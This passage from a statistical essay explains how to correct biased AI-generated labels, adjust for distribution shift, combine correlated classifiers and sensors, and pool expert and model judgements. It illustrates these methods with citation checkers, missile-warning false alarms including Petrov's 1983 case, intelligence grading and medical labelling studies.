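Discounting reduces a bias without removing it. If the AI labels overstate a share by 6 points and have as much total weight as the real ones, the estimate will be 3 points too high. Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, therefore use the real labels to correct the AI predictions first. They estimated the lower quartile of gene activity in yeast, giving the predictions as much weight as the labels. Without correction, the 90% intervals almost never contained the true value;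 correction largely fixed this. In the skin disease task, now with GPT-5.5, the best gain in accuracy rose from 1.5 to 4.9 percentage points. Correction also made it much less important to choose the weight carefully, since the corrected prior helped at every weight tested, from 0.01 to 64 times that of the real labels.

### Treating past errors as random draws

An organisation may have no labels from the new population but good records of how far the model was off elsewhere. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, by Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha of Meta (2026), proposes a way to use such records. It treats the gap between the model-based value and the true value in each setting, such as a website, time period or experiment, as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean $\rho$ and variance $\gamma^2$. The mean is the model's usual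 bias, and the variance describes how much the bias changes from one setting to the next.

For each of $m$ past settings, the analyst needs the observed gap $d_k$, which is the model-based estimate minus the estimate from labels, and its sampling variance $s_k^2$. The two unknowns are then

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} d_k, \qquad \hat\gamma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(d_k-\hat\rho)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k^2.$$

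The second formula subtracts the sampling variance because observed gaps would differ by chance even if the bias were constant. If the result is negative, the analyst uses zero. For a new setting with model-based estimate $\hat\theta^*$ and sampling variance $\sigma_*^2$, the 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta^* - \hat\rho \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\sigma_*^2+\hat\gamma^2}.$$

Suppose that five past conferences used a citation checker and also labelled a random sample of references:

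| Conference | References flagged | Fakes, from labels | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2 |
| B | 8.5% | 4.5% | 4 |
| C | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1 |
| D | 9.0% | 4.0% | 5 |
| E | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3 |

The average gap is 3 points, so $\hat\rho = 3$. The squared deviations from it are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. If each gap has a sampling variance of 0.5, then $\hat\gamma^2 = 1.5$. A sixth conference has 10,000 references, and the checker flags 8% of them. The usual interval is 7.5% to 8.5%. The adjusted estimate is 5%, with an interval of 2.5% to 7.5%. Almost all of the adjusted interval's width comes from $\hat\gamma^2$, so checking more references at the sixth conference would barely narrow it.

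Five settings are very few for estimating a variance. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues suggest a bootstrap for such cases. Each round draws five conferences at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates $\hat\rho$ and $\hat\gamma^2$, and draws a possible true share from the resulting distribution. The interval covers the middle 95% of these draws, and in this example it is hardly wider than before. A standard small-sample formula based on the t-distribution gives about 0.5% to 9.5%, which probably better reflects the uncertainty of an estimate from five gaps.

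The adjustment needs only summary figures from past settings, not individual records, and an analyst can apply it on top of another correction. In simulations, Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues varied the mix of cases and the relation between features and outcomes. The uncorrected model's intervals contained the true share too rarely in every condition. Ordinary prediction-powered inference, with labels from other settings, did better at first but got worse as samples grew, because its intervals shrank around a biased estimate. The adjustment kept coverage much more stable. Coverage could still fall short when the bias was severe and there were only a few past settings, but the bootstrap reduced this problem. When another method had already removed the bias, the adjustment widened the intervals only slightly.

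They also tested it on real data by hiding the labels of one setting at a time. They counted a test as a success if the model-based 95% interval overlapped the interval from the hidden labels.

| Test | Overlap before | Overlap after | Width before | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic comments at 25 online publications | 64% | 96% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Long-term effects in controlled experiments | 68% | 100% | 1.2 | 2.9 |

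The widths are relative to the width of the interval from the labels. Overlap is a lenient criterion, because two intervals can overlap even if one misses the true value. The adjusted intervals for long-term effects were also almost three times as wide as those from waiting for the real outcomes.

### Reweighted conformal intervals

Conformal prediction gives an interval for a single case rather than a population. In its simplest form, the analyst measures the model's errors on a set of labelled cases and makes the new interval wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of those cases. This works if the new case comes from the same population as the labelled ones. Under label shift, the analyst can weight each labelled case by how much more common its outcome has become, so each severe case counts double if severe cases are now twice as common.

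In *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, Choi (2026) tested reweighting on simulated data. At the largest shift, ordinary 90% intervals covered only 83.9% of the new outcomes, while reweighted ones covered 90%. But the simulation satisfied the label shift assumption, and the exact size of the shift was known. The method also requires that every outcome in the new population was possible in the old one. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the weights, and an error in them affects the intervals.

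### If the next shift is unlike the past ones

The main objection to learning from past errors is that the next shift may be different. Suppose that authors at the sixth conference use a new writing tool whose invented references the checker usually accepts. The true share of fakes is 12%, but the checker still flags 8%. The gap is −4 points, nearly six standard deviations from the past average. The adjusted interval, 2.5% to 7.5%, misses the true share, and subtracting $\hat\rho$ moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct for a drastic change unlike anything in the past settings. Hiding one past setting at a time doesn't test for such a change, because the hidden setting comes from the same collection as the others.

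One reply is that the unadjusted interval makes a stronger assumption, that the gap is zero, which was wrong at all five past conferences. This is a good reason to prefer the adjustment when nothing suggests a new kind of change, but a weaker one when something does. An analyst who expects errors of a similar size but can't predict their direction, as with historical polling errors, could keep the estimate at 8% and widen the interval by the typical size of the gaps. This gives 1.6% to 14.4%, which includes 12% but is too wide for many purposes.

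Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues also propose giving more weight to past settings that are recent or similar to the new one. The basic formulas ignore order, so gaps that rose steadily from 1 to 5 points would give the same $\hat\rho$ of 3 as the gaps in the table, even though the next gap might well be 6. If each conference counts half as much as the one after it, $\hat\rho$ rises to 4.2, which is closer to 6 but still below the trend. This weighting also leaves the equivalent of fewer than three settings for estimating the variance.

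A small labelled sample from the new conference is a better safeguard. If people checked 200 random references and found 24 fakes, the 95% interval from those labels would be about 8% to 17%, entirely above the adjusted interval. To allow for such a conflict, the analyst could use a mixture prior with an informative part based on the adjusted estimate and a vague part that gets most of the weight if the labels differ strongly from that estimate.

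## Adding independent evidence and checking that it is independent

At a base rate of 2%, a citation checker's score with a likelihood ratio of 19 means a 28% chance that the reference is fake. A second checker's score with the same ratio raises this to 88% if the two checkers' errors are unrelated. If the second checker is the first one under another name, the probability stays at 28%. For most pairs of sources, the probability is somewhere between these two values.

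### When likelihood ratios multiply

Let $A$ be a flag from the first checker and $B$ a flag from the second. Whether or not the checkers are independent, the rules of probability give

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(A \mid \text{fake})}{P(A \mid \text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{fake})}{P(B \mid A, \text{genuine})}.$$

The last ratio covers only references that the first checker has flagged. If the two checkers are conditionally independent, the first flag doesn't change how often the second checker flags fake references or genuine ones. The last ratio then equals the second checker's ordinary likelihood ratio, so we can multiply the two checkers' likelihood ratios.

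Suppose two checkers each catch 90% of fake references and wrongly flag 5% of genuine ones, so that a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 18. If the checkers are independent, two flags have a combined ratio of 324, and at a base rate of 2%, a reference flagged by both has an 87% probability of being fake. But if both search the same incomplete database, the second might flag half of the genuine references that the first flags. Its flag then adds a ratio of only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the probability falls to 40%. Testing each checker separately would not reveal this dependence, because each still flags 5% of all genuine references.

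Overall agreement isn't a good test either, since two accurate checkers agree on most references because both are right. The analyst has to count how many references known to be genuine are flagged by both checkers. Among 200 such references, independent checkers would both flag 0.5 on average, and the checkers with the shared database would both flag five. With a few hundred labels, the analyst can therefore detect dependence this strong but can't measure it precisely.

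### Dividing by 1 + r

When checkers output scores, a correlation can describe the error they share. Assume that each checker's scores are normally distributed with variance 1, around a mean of 0 for genuine references and $d$ for fake ones. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two checkers' scores among references of the same status. If $r$ is positive, a genuine reference that gets a suspicious score from one checker tends to get one from the other.

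For a normal signal $x$ with variance $v$, the log likelihood ratio is

$$\ln L = \frac{d\,x - d^2/2}{v}.$$

With two equally good signals, all the information is in their average, $m = (x_1+x_2)/2$. The difference between them is no help, because it averages zero for fake and genuine references alike and is independent of $m$. The average has a variance of $(1+r)/2$, so putting $m$ in place of $x$ gives

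$$\ln L = \frac{d\,m - d^2/2}{(1+r)/2} = \frac{\ln L_1 + \ln L_2}{1+r}.$$

The analyst adds the two log ratios as usual and then divides the sum by $1+r$. For two ratios of 19, the logs sum to 5.89. With $r = 0.6$, dividing gives 3.68, which corresponds to a combined ratio of 40.

| Error correlation | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 361 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 135 | 73% |
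| 0.4 | 67 | 58% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 26 | 35% |
| 1 | 19 | 28% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 more than halves the combined ratio. With $n$ equally correlated sources, the divisor is $1+(n-1)r$. At $r = 0.6$, ten checkers that each give a ratio of 19 raise the probability to 67%, and adding more checkers could not raise it above about 73%.

The simple rule doesn't work for signals of unequal quality. At $r = 0.6$, a checker with 60% of the better checker's $d$ adds nothing when the two are combined, although it would be useful alone. The rule also assumes that one number describes the dependence everywhere, but two sources can have a low correlation on ordinary cases and still fail together completely in a rare situation.

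### Why sources fail together

Sources share errors if they learned from the same data, examine the same input, or if one repeats the other. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) measured how strongly the outputs of several pairs of sources were correlated among cases with the same true outcome. Some pairs were classifiers that sort DNA sequences into three types, and others were bookmakers setting odds on football matches.

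| Pair of sources | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same method and training data, different settings | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Same method, different training data | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| Different methods, same training data | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Two bookmakers | 0.96 to 1.00 |

Changing either the method or the training data greatly reduced the dependence between the two classifiers, but neither change came close to making them independent. Both still classified the same sequences, some of which are probably hard for any method. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore a more realistic starting guess than zero for two classifiers with the same task.

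Repeated evidence is harder to notice when it appears in a different form. Two newspapers that rewrite the same agency report provide only one source of evidence, and a forecaster who reads the polls and then consults a model built on them may count the polls twice.

Distribution shift can also create a shared error where none existed. Suppose the two checkers with 5% false positive rates were independent when their developers tested them, but neither database contains papers from the past year. Each checker now wrongly flags half of the genuine references to new papers, which make up a quarter of all references. The table shows three ways to calculate what two flags mean, for a base rate of 2% among both old and new papers.

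| Calculation | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ratios from the old tests | 324 | 87% |
| Remeasure each checker, then multiply | 31 | 38% |
| Measure how often both flag the same reference | 12.6 | 20% |

Only the last answer is correct. Testing each checker again fixes only part of the problem, because the new false alarms fall on the same references. The analyst can do better by including their common cause, the age of the paper. For a paper of known age the checkers are independent again, so two flags mean a probability of 87% for an old paper and 6% for a new one. Someone has to think of age first, and the citation tests give a reason to, because GPT-5.1 raised far more false alarms on newer papers. Another model without knowledge of those papers would probably wrongly flag many of the same references.

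### Models that learn how to combine classifiers

With hundreds of sources, it is impractical to work out every likelihood ratio by hand. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) uses a method that estimates each source's confusion matrix and the unknown true categories together. The method starts with a rough guess at every matrix and combines the sources' answers to estimate the probability of each category for each case. It then uses those probabilities to improve the matrices, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

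The test of the Bayesian method used data from Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, a project in which volunteers look at images of possible exploding stars. Each volunteer's answers produced a score of −1 (very unlikely to be a supernova), 1 (possibly one) or 3 (very likely one). The test covered 963 images and 1,705 volunteers, and astronomers had determined which objects were supernovae by analysing their light. The Bayesian method ranked the images far better than the average score, which the project itself used. A weighted sum that penalised volunteers for mistakes was only slightly better than the average, and majority voting was no better.

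The volunteers' habits help explain the gap. One group of several hundred people gave a score of −1 to almost everything, and another almost never did. An average treats a −1 from either group the same. A confusion matrix for each volunteer shows that a −1 from someone who always gives that score has a likelihood ratio near 1. Simpson and colleagues also built a version in which the matrices change over time as volunteers learn.

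Their method assumes conditional independence. They report that in earlier work it did as well as slower methods that model dependence, but their own test measured ranking. Counting shared evidence twice makes probabilities too extreme, but often barely changes the ranking. Under the $1+r$ rule, with the same $r$ for every case, the ranking doesn't change at all. An analyst can therefore often ignore the correlation when only deciding which images to examine first, but not when estimating a probability.

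If few cases have labels, the method estimates each source's reliability largely from its agreement with the others. Ten volunteers who missed a supernova for the same reason would then appear accurate, and the one person who spotted it would appear unreliable.

Trick and Rothkopf's model learns the correlation between two classifiers' outputs from labelled cases. For each true category, it describes each classifier's probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of numbers that add up to 1. The model builds the two outputs from random quantities, some shared and some separate, and a larger shared part means a higher correlation. For a new case, it compares how probable the observed pair of outputs would be under each category.

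If two classifiers both give probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, multiplying them and rescaling raises the 0.6 to 0.82. In Trick and Rothkopf's corresponding example, the combined probability falls towards 0.6 as the assumed correlation rises, reaching 0.6 at a correlation of 1. In their first simulation, their model's log loss was 0.94 when the classifiers correlated perfectly, 0.89 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 at zero, so a correlation of 0.5 removed about half the benefit of the second classifier. At high correlations, the methods that assumed independence did worse than a single classifier.

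The results on real data were similar. For the two DNA pairs with moderate correlations, the model outperformed both individual classifiers and fusion methods that assumed independence. Combining pairs with correlations near 1 brought no gain. The model also had a lower log loss than an earlier method for correlated classifiers on every dataset, for example 0.301 against 0.421 for the DNA classifiers with different training data. However, each of the five random test sets had only 60 cases, and some differences were well within the variation between sets. The football results were also poor in absolute terms. The model's log losses for the two pairs of bookmakers were 1.056 and 1.108, compared with 1.099 for giving each of the three outcomes a probability of one third.

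Any such model learns the correlation in the population its labels came from. In the example with new papers, it would have learned a correlation of zero and returned 87%.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets a source leave part of its belief unassigned instead of spreading it over the categories, but its standard combination rule also assumes that the sources are independent, as Al-Ani and Deriche (2011) note in *A New Technique for Combining Multiple Classifiers using The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*.

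### Choosing sources by triangulation

An analyst who can't measure a correlation can still look for sources that are unlikely to share errors. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking for shared errors by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods, for example sociability and diligence, each by questionnaire and by colleagues' ratings. The two measures of sociability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than the two questionnaires do. If the two questionnaires correlate more strongly, the questionnaire scores probably reflect how people fill in questionnaires more than how sociable they are.

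Triangulation applies this idea to whole studies. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as strengthening a causal conclusion by combining approaches whose main biases are different and largely unrelated. They require that the approaches address the same question and that the comparison account for the duration and timing of exposure to the suspected cause. They also say researchers should name each approach's main biases and, where they can, the direction in which each would push the result.

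Two methods are most useful together when their biases run in opposite directions. For example, researchers who study bowel cancer may ask patients about a past habit and compare their answers with those of healthy people. Patients tend to over-report anything they think is dangerous, which exaggerates the effect. Comparing them with people who have other cancers reduces this problem, but the habit may have caused some of those cancers too, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. If the first comparison suggests that the habit raises the risk by 80% and the second by 30%, the truth probably lies between them. If both methods exaggerated the effect, they would not provide a lower limit.

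Lawlor and colleagues' first worked example concerns systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, and coronary heart disease. They re-examined a comparison by Ference and colleagues of three approaches:

| | Cohort studies | Drug trials | Genetic variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 958,074 adults followed over time | 109,797 people assigned to treatments at random | 22,223 patients and 64,762 others |
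| Average time at lower pressure | 13.2 years | 4.6 years | 54.9 years |
| Expected bias | Exaggeration, because weight and height also play a part | Exaggeration, because the analysis ignores the drugs' effect on diastolic pressure | Little |
| Estimated benefit | Middle | Smallest | Largest |

Mendelian randomisation compares people who inherited genetic variants that slightly lower blood pressure with people who did not. Since parents pass on genes more or less at random, this resembles a trial that begins at conception.

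All three approaches showed that lower blood pressure reduces the risk of heart disease, but they disagreed about how much. If bias explained the disagreement, the cohorts and trials should have shown larger benefits than the genetic studies, but they showed smaller ones. The estimated benefit was instead larger where exposure was longer. Lawlor and colleagues conclude that lower blood pressure prevents heart disease and that the benefit grows with time.

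The first conclusion seems secure, because weight, an error in handling diastolic pressure and an unrelated genetic effect are unlikely to all produce the same false result. The second is weaker because it rests on three points and requires the genetic estimate to be nearly unbiased. The case also falls short of Lawlor and colleagues' ideal, since neither of the two expected biases would make the benefit look too small.

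Studies with different designs can share the same bias. Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme, and variants of the gene *HMGCR* have a similar effect on the same enzyme. If blocking the enzyme protects the heart in some way unrelated to cholesterol, both a statin trial and a study of these variants would lead researchers to attribute that protection to lower cholesterol. Lawlor and colleagues therefore advise against treating the two as separate evidence about cholesterol. They also don't count several statistical analyses of one dataset as separate evidence, because an unmeasured cause would distort all of them.

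*Evidence Triangulation in Health Research* (2025) likewise holds that agreement between studies makes conclusions much stronger when the studies' biases should be unrelated. How much stronger is usually a matter of judgement. Lawlor acknowledged at a workshop that epidemiologists need a more formal version of triangulation to use in practice, according to the National Academies' *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022).

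### Infrared and radar in missile warning

The US missile warning system looks for two different physical signs of an attack, an approach its operators call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the infrared radiation from a rocket's hot exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars later pick up echoes from the missile itself. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command that rates warning coverage by the ability to detect a launch both ways. The military may have since replaced the instruction.

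Infrared sensors and radars make errors for different reasons. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, as the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts. The moon would not have looked like rocket exhaust to an infrared satellite.

A hypothetical example shows the value of the second sensor. If each sensor gives one ten-minute false alarm a year, independent false alarms would overlap only about once in 26,000 years. But if one false alarm in a hundred comes from a fault that affects both sensors, such as a failure in a computer that handles both signals, a double false alarm would occur about once a century. Almost all double false alarms would then have a common cause, so reducing shared faults would prevent many more of them than improving either sensor.

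Shared computers have caused false alarms. On 9 November 1979, data from software that simulated a Soviet attack reached the regular warning display at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command. The same attack appeared on screens at Strategic Air Command and the National Military Command Center, so three command posts agreed, but all their data came from one source. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. According to a later account by Robert Gates, a former official, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to call President Carter when an aide reported that other warning systems showed no launches.

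In June 1980, a faulty chip produced false counts of attacking missiles. The counts at different command posts did not always match, and the raw sensor data showed no missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

The 2011 instruction guards against some of these problems. Sensor reports travel over both a fast and a slow communication path, so at least one copy is likely to arrive. Software then deletes the duplicate before anyone can process it as a second event. Hayes points out that regional and strategic warning still share satellites and ground stations, so a single fault could affect both.

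### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service less than a year earlier reported a missile launch from the United States. It soon reported four more. Podvig (2025) relates in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the crew at the satellite command centre south of Moscow checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the centre, reported the alarm as false.

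Petrov later gave three other reasons. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense year, the system was new and its reliability was doubtful, and he thought the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles. The last reason is a likelihood ratio argument. A report of five missiles was much more probable if the system was faulty than if the attack was real, because Petrov expected a real attack to involve hundreds.

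The five reports were not five independent pieces of evidence either. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The satellite, the base and the sun were almost exactly in line at that moment, so clouds could have lit up one after another and produced the successive reports. This is still an inference, but it fits the Soviet investigation's reported finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

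Accounts differ on the role of radar. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) lists the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons for doubt, and Physics Today reports that ground radar showed nothing unusual. In the first minutes, however, the lack of radar confirmation was little evidence against an attack, because Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, at most about 15 minutes before impact. The satellites were meant to double that warning time.

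Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated" in the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The alarm seems to have gone up the whole chain of command automatically, so others would have assessed it too. Soviet procedure also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. At most, commanders would probably have sent a preliminary command, which only made a later launch order possible.

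This account is convincing, but it has fewer independent sources than it seems. Podvig wrote the 2025 paper, co-wrote the 2000 article and is the expert who disputes the popular story in Korducki's article. Much of what is known about events in the control room comes from Petrov. Podvig notes that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents exist and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

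The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using an additional satellite to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle. Although the new sensor was another satellite rather than a radar, it removed the common cause of error, because sunlight could not reflect toward both viewpoints at once.

A second sensor is useful only while it can still detect the target. The Mitchell Institute (2022) warned that American ground radars could not track new low-flying hypersonic missiles from China and Russia in time to give warning. If a radar detects 95% of missiles and almost never gives a false alarm, no detection divides the odds of an attack by about 20. If it detects only 30% of the new missiles, no detection divides the odds by only 1.4. A rule requiring both sensors to confirm an attack would then miss most real attacks.

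Waiting for confirmation also takes time. For short-range missiles aimed at forces in the field, the 2011 instruction puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Taking cover unnecessarily does little harm, while a mistaken nuclear launch could not be undone.

### Grading sources and testing competing hypotheses

NATO's system for grading intelligence reports, also called the Admiralty code, gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The best number, 1, means that other independent sources have confirmed the information. The two grades are separate because a reliable person can pass on a false rumour. People struggle to keep the two grades separate. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in a 1968 study for the US Army that most reports received matching grades, such as B2. A grade of 1 is also only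 as reliable as the check that the sources are independent, since two informants may have heard the same story from one person.

The former CIA officer Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst first makes a table with all plausible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then marks whether each item of evidence is consistent with each explanation. An item that fits every explanation equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help to choose between them. Heuer recommended trying to reject explanations and favouring the one with the least evidence against it. In 1983, a launch report fitted both an attack and a technical fault, but the small number of missiles counted against an attack.

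The method encourages people to consider alternatives, but its basic table leaves out base rates, and a report and its repeat take up two rows, just as two independent reports would. Experiments have given the method little support. Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced the tendency to favour one's first hypothesis, but only among people without professional experience of analysis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

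Simple arithmetic helped much more in the same study. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging removes errors that differ between people but not an error they all share, so this result doesn't show that averaging would work as well for analysts who had all read the same misleading report.

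### When agreement is worth little

A sceptic could still object that people overrate agreement, because the shared errors that matter most are the ones nobody has thought of. Even a small allowance for such errors greatly changes the result. The next table again uses checkers that catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine references, at a base rate of 2%. The last column adds an unknown fault that makes every checker flag the same 1% of genuine references.

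| Checkers, all of which flag the reference | Probability of a fake if independent | Probability with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 2 | 87% | 57% |
| 3 | 99% | 60% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 42% |

If a shared fault could make every checker flag every item, then beyond some point, each additional checker that agrees makes it less likely that the item is fake. Ten independent checkers that each catch 90% of fakes would all flag the same fake only 35% of the time, whereas the fault would make them all flag it every time. Perfect agreement among many imperfect sources is therefore a reason to look for a common cause.

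The objection holds for the third and later checkers but not for the second, which raises the probability from 24% to 57%. After that, a different kind of check would raise it much more than eight further checkers would. A librarian who has not seen the flags could look for the paper in the journal's own table of contents. If this search has the same error rates as the checkers but not the fault they share, failing to find the paper would raise the probability from 57% to 96%.

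## Adding expert judgement

A person may know something about a case that no model or sensor has recorded. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Suppose a newly broken leg is 500 times as common on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. The odds that he will go then fall from 9 to 0.018, a probability of about 2%.

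The formula misses the professor's broken leg because such injuries are rare, so past evenings contain too few examples to learn from. An expert may also recognise that a case is unusual without knowing how it will turn out. For example, a librarian might notice that a reference comes from a court archive that no citation checker covers. That is a reason to temper the checker's likelihood ratio, but it doesn't make the reference more likely to be fake or genuine.

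Meehl thought experts should rarely override formulas. He reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them a simple formula predicted at least as well as trained clinicians. Broken-leg cases, in which an expert knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks, are rare, and people tend to see them too often. An analyst can guard against this by asking the expert to name the missing fact and estimate its likelihood ratio. If the fact is independent of what the model already used, the analyst can multiply the model's odds by that ratio.

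### Linear and logarithmic opinion pools

Often the expert gives only an overall probability. Let $p_M$ be the model's probability, $p_E$ the expert's, and $w$ the weight on the expert. A linear opinion pool averages the probabilities:

$$p = w\,p_E + (1-w)\,p_M.$$

A logarithmic pool averages the log odds instead, which is the same as multiplying powers of the odds:

$$\text{odds} = \left(\frac{p_E}{1-p_E}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{p_M}{1-p_M}\right)^{1-w}.$$

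Suppose a citation checker gives a reference a 28% chance of being fake, after correction for the base rate, and a librarian says 90%. With equal weights, the linear pool averages the two probabilities and gives 59%. The logarithmic pool takes the square root of the product of the odds, 0.39 and 9, which gives odds of 1.87, or a probability of 65%.

| Checker | Librarian | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
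|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 90% | 59% | 65% |
| 28% | 99.9% | 64% | 95% |
| 28% | 28% | 28% | 28% |

A nearly certain opinion dominates the logarithmic pool. This is useful if the librarian has found a decisive fact that the classifier lacks, but dangerous if the librarian is merely overconfident. Both pools are limited because their result always lies between the two inputs, as the last row shows. If the two opinions of 28% came from independent evidence at a base rate of 2%, the right answer would be 88%. Pools therefore suit opinions that rest largely on the same information.

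One remedy is to extremise, which means multiplying the averaged log odds by a number above 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system built from language models, multiplies by √3. Two forecasts of 70% then combine to 81%. On 498 questions, this correction improved the Brier score of the system's averaged forecasts from 0.114 to 0.108. But multiplying pushes forecasts away from 50% rather than from the base rate. It would turn the two opinions of 28% into 16%, although each is well above the base rate of 2%.

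### When the expert has seen the model's answer

Pooling opinions and multiplying likelihood ratios both give the wrong answer if one opinion already includes the other. Suppose the librarian has independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the librarian has also seen the checker's 28% and updates correctly, the librarian will report 54%. This already takes the checker's estimate into account, so it should be used as the final answer and not combined with the 28% again.

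The librarian's estimate of 54% already takes the checker's result into account. Averaging it with the checker's 28% gives 41%, which discards part of the librarian's evidence. Treating it as a separate opinion causes a larger error. Dividing the librarian's odds by the base-rate odds gives an apparent likelihood ratio of 57, which is the librarian's actual ratio of 3 multiplied by the checker's 19. Multiplying the checker's odds by 57 then counts the checker's evidence twice and gives a probability of 96%.

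Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, measured a related loss when language models gave the second opinion. They combined the models' forecasts with existing ones from markets, crowds and statistical methods. If a model saw the existing forecast first, the potential gain from combining the two fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072 on the Brier score. The simplest protection is for experts to write down a probability before they see the classifier's.

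### Formal methods for combining people and models

Many experts give a verdict instead of a probability. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, developed a method for this case. It calibrates the model with temperature scaling and estimates the person's confusion matrix. If the person chooses label $i$, the combined probability of category $j$ is

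$$P(j \mid i, \text{model}) = \frac{\phi_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum_k \phi_{ik}\,m_k},$$

where $m_j$ is the model's calibrated probability for category $j$ and $\phi_{ij}$ is how often the person says $i$ when the truth is $j$. With two categories, this just multiplies the model's odds by the person's likelihood ratio. If a librarian calls 80% of fake references and 10% of genuine ones fake, that verdict has a ratio of 8 and raises the checker's 28% to 76%.

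Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images that people had classified. The table gives average error rates for one type of network on each set.

| Pictures | Person alone | Model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, 10 categories | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H, 16 categories, distorted | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The combination was more accurate than the person alone, even though the model was less accurate than the person. As few as ten labelled pictures were enough to fit the method, because it starts by assuming that the person is about as accurate as the model and equally good at every category. The model's probabilities were essential, since combining the person's label with only the model's top choice did not work on CIFAR-10H.

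Kerrigan and colleagues also tested the effect of calibration by changing a model's confidence without changing its top choices. When the model was overconfident, the combined error rate moved towards the model's own, and when it was underconfident, towards the person's. This is a problem under distribution shift because a model that has become overconfident will outweigh the person's judgement in the cases where that judgement is most needed.

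The formula also assumes that the person and the model are conditionally independent. Their dependence appeared weak in both sets of pictures. When Kerrigan and colleagues replaced the person with a second model, the combination often failed to beat the better model alone, and they suspect the models' errors were too alike.

Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, model the dependence among experts and a classifier directly, though for a different purpose: to predict the majority verdict of a panel of experts while consulting as few of them as possible. Their model treats each expert's verdict as a draw from hidden probabilities. It assumes that the log odds of all the experts and the classifier follow one multivariate normal distribution, and it learns the correlations as cases arrive. For each new case, the method consults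 the expert whose answer would reduce the uncertainty most, and repeats this until the estimated chance of mispredicting the majority is below a chosen limit.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays read by five radiologists and colon images read by three pathologists, in runs of 250 images. To predict every majority verdict correctly, the method needed an average of 2.55 radiologists per X-ray, compared with 3.16 for an earlier method. For the colon images, it needed 1.58 pathologists instead of 1.82. An adapted version of Kerrigan and colleagues' method never reached zero errors, even after consulting every expert, because its prediction could match a dissenting expert's reading instead of the majority's.

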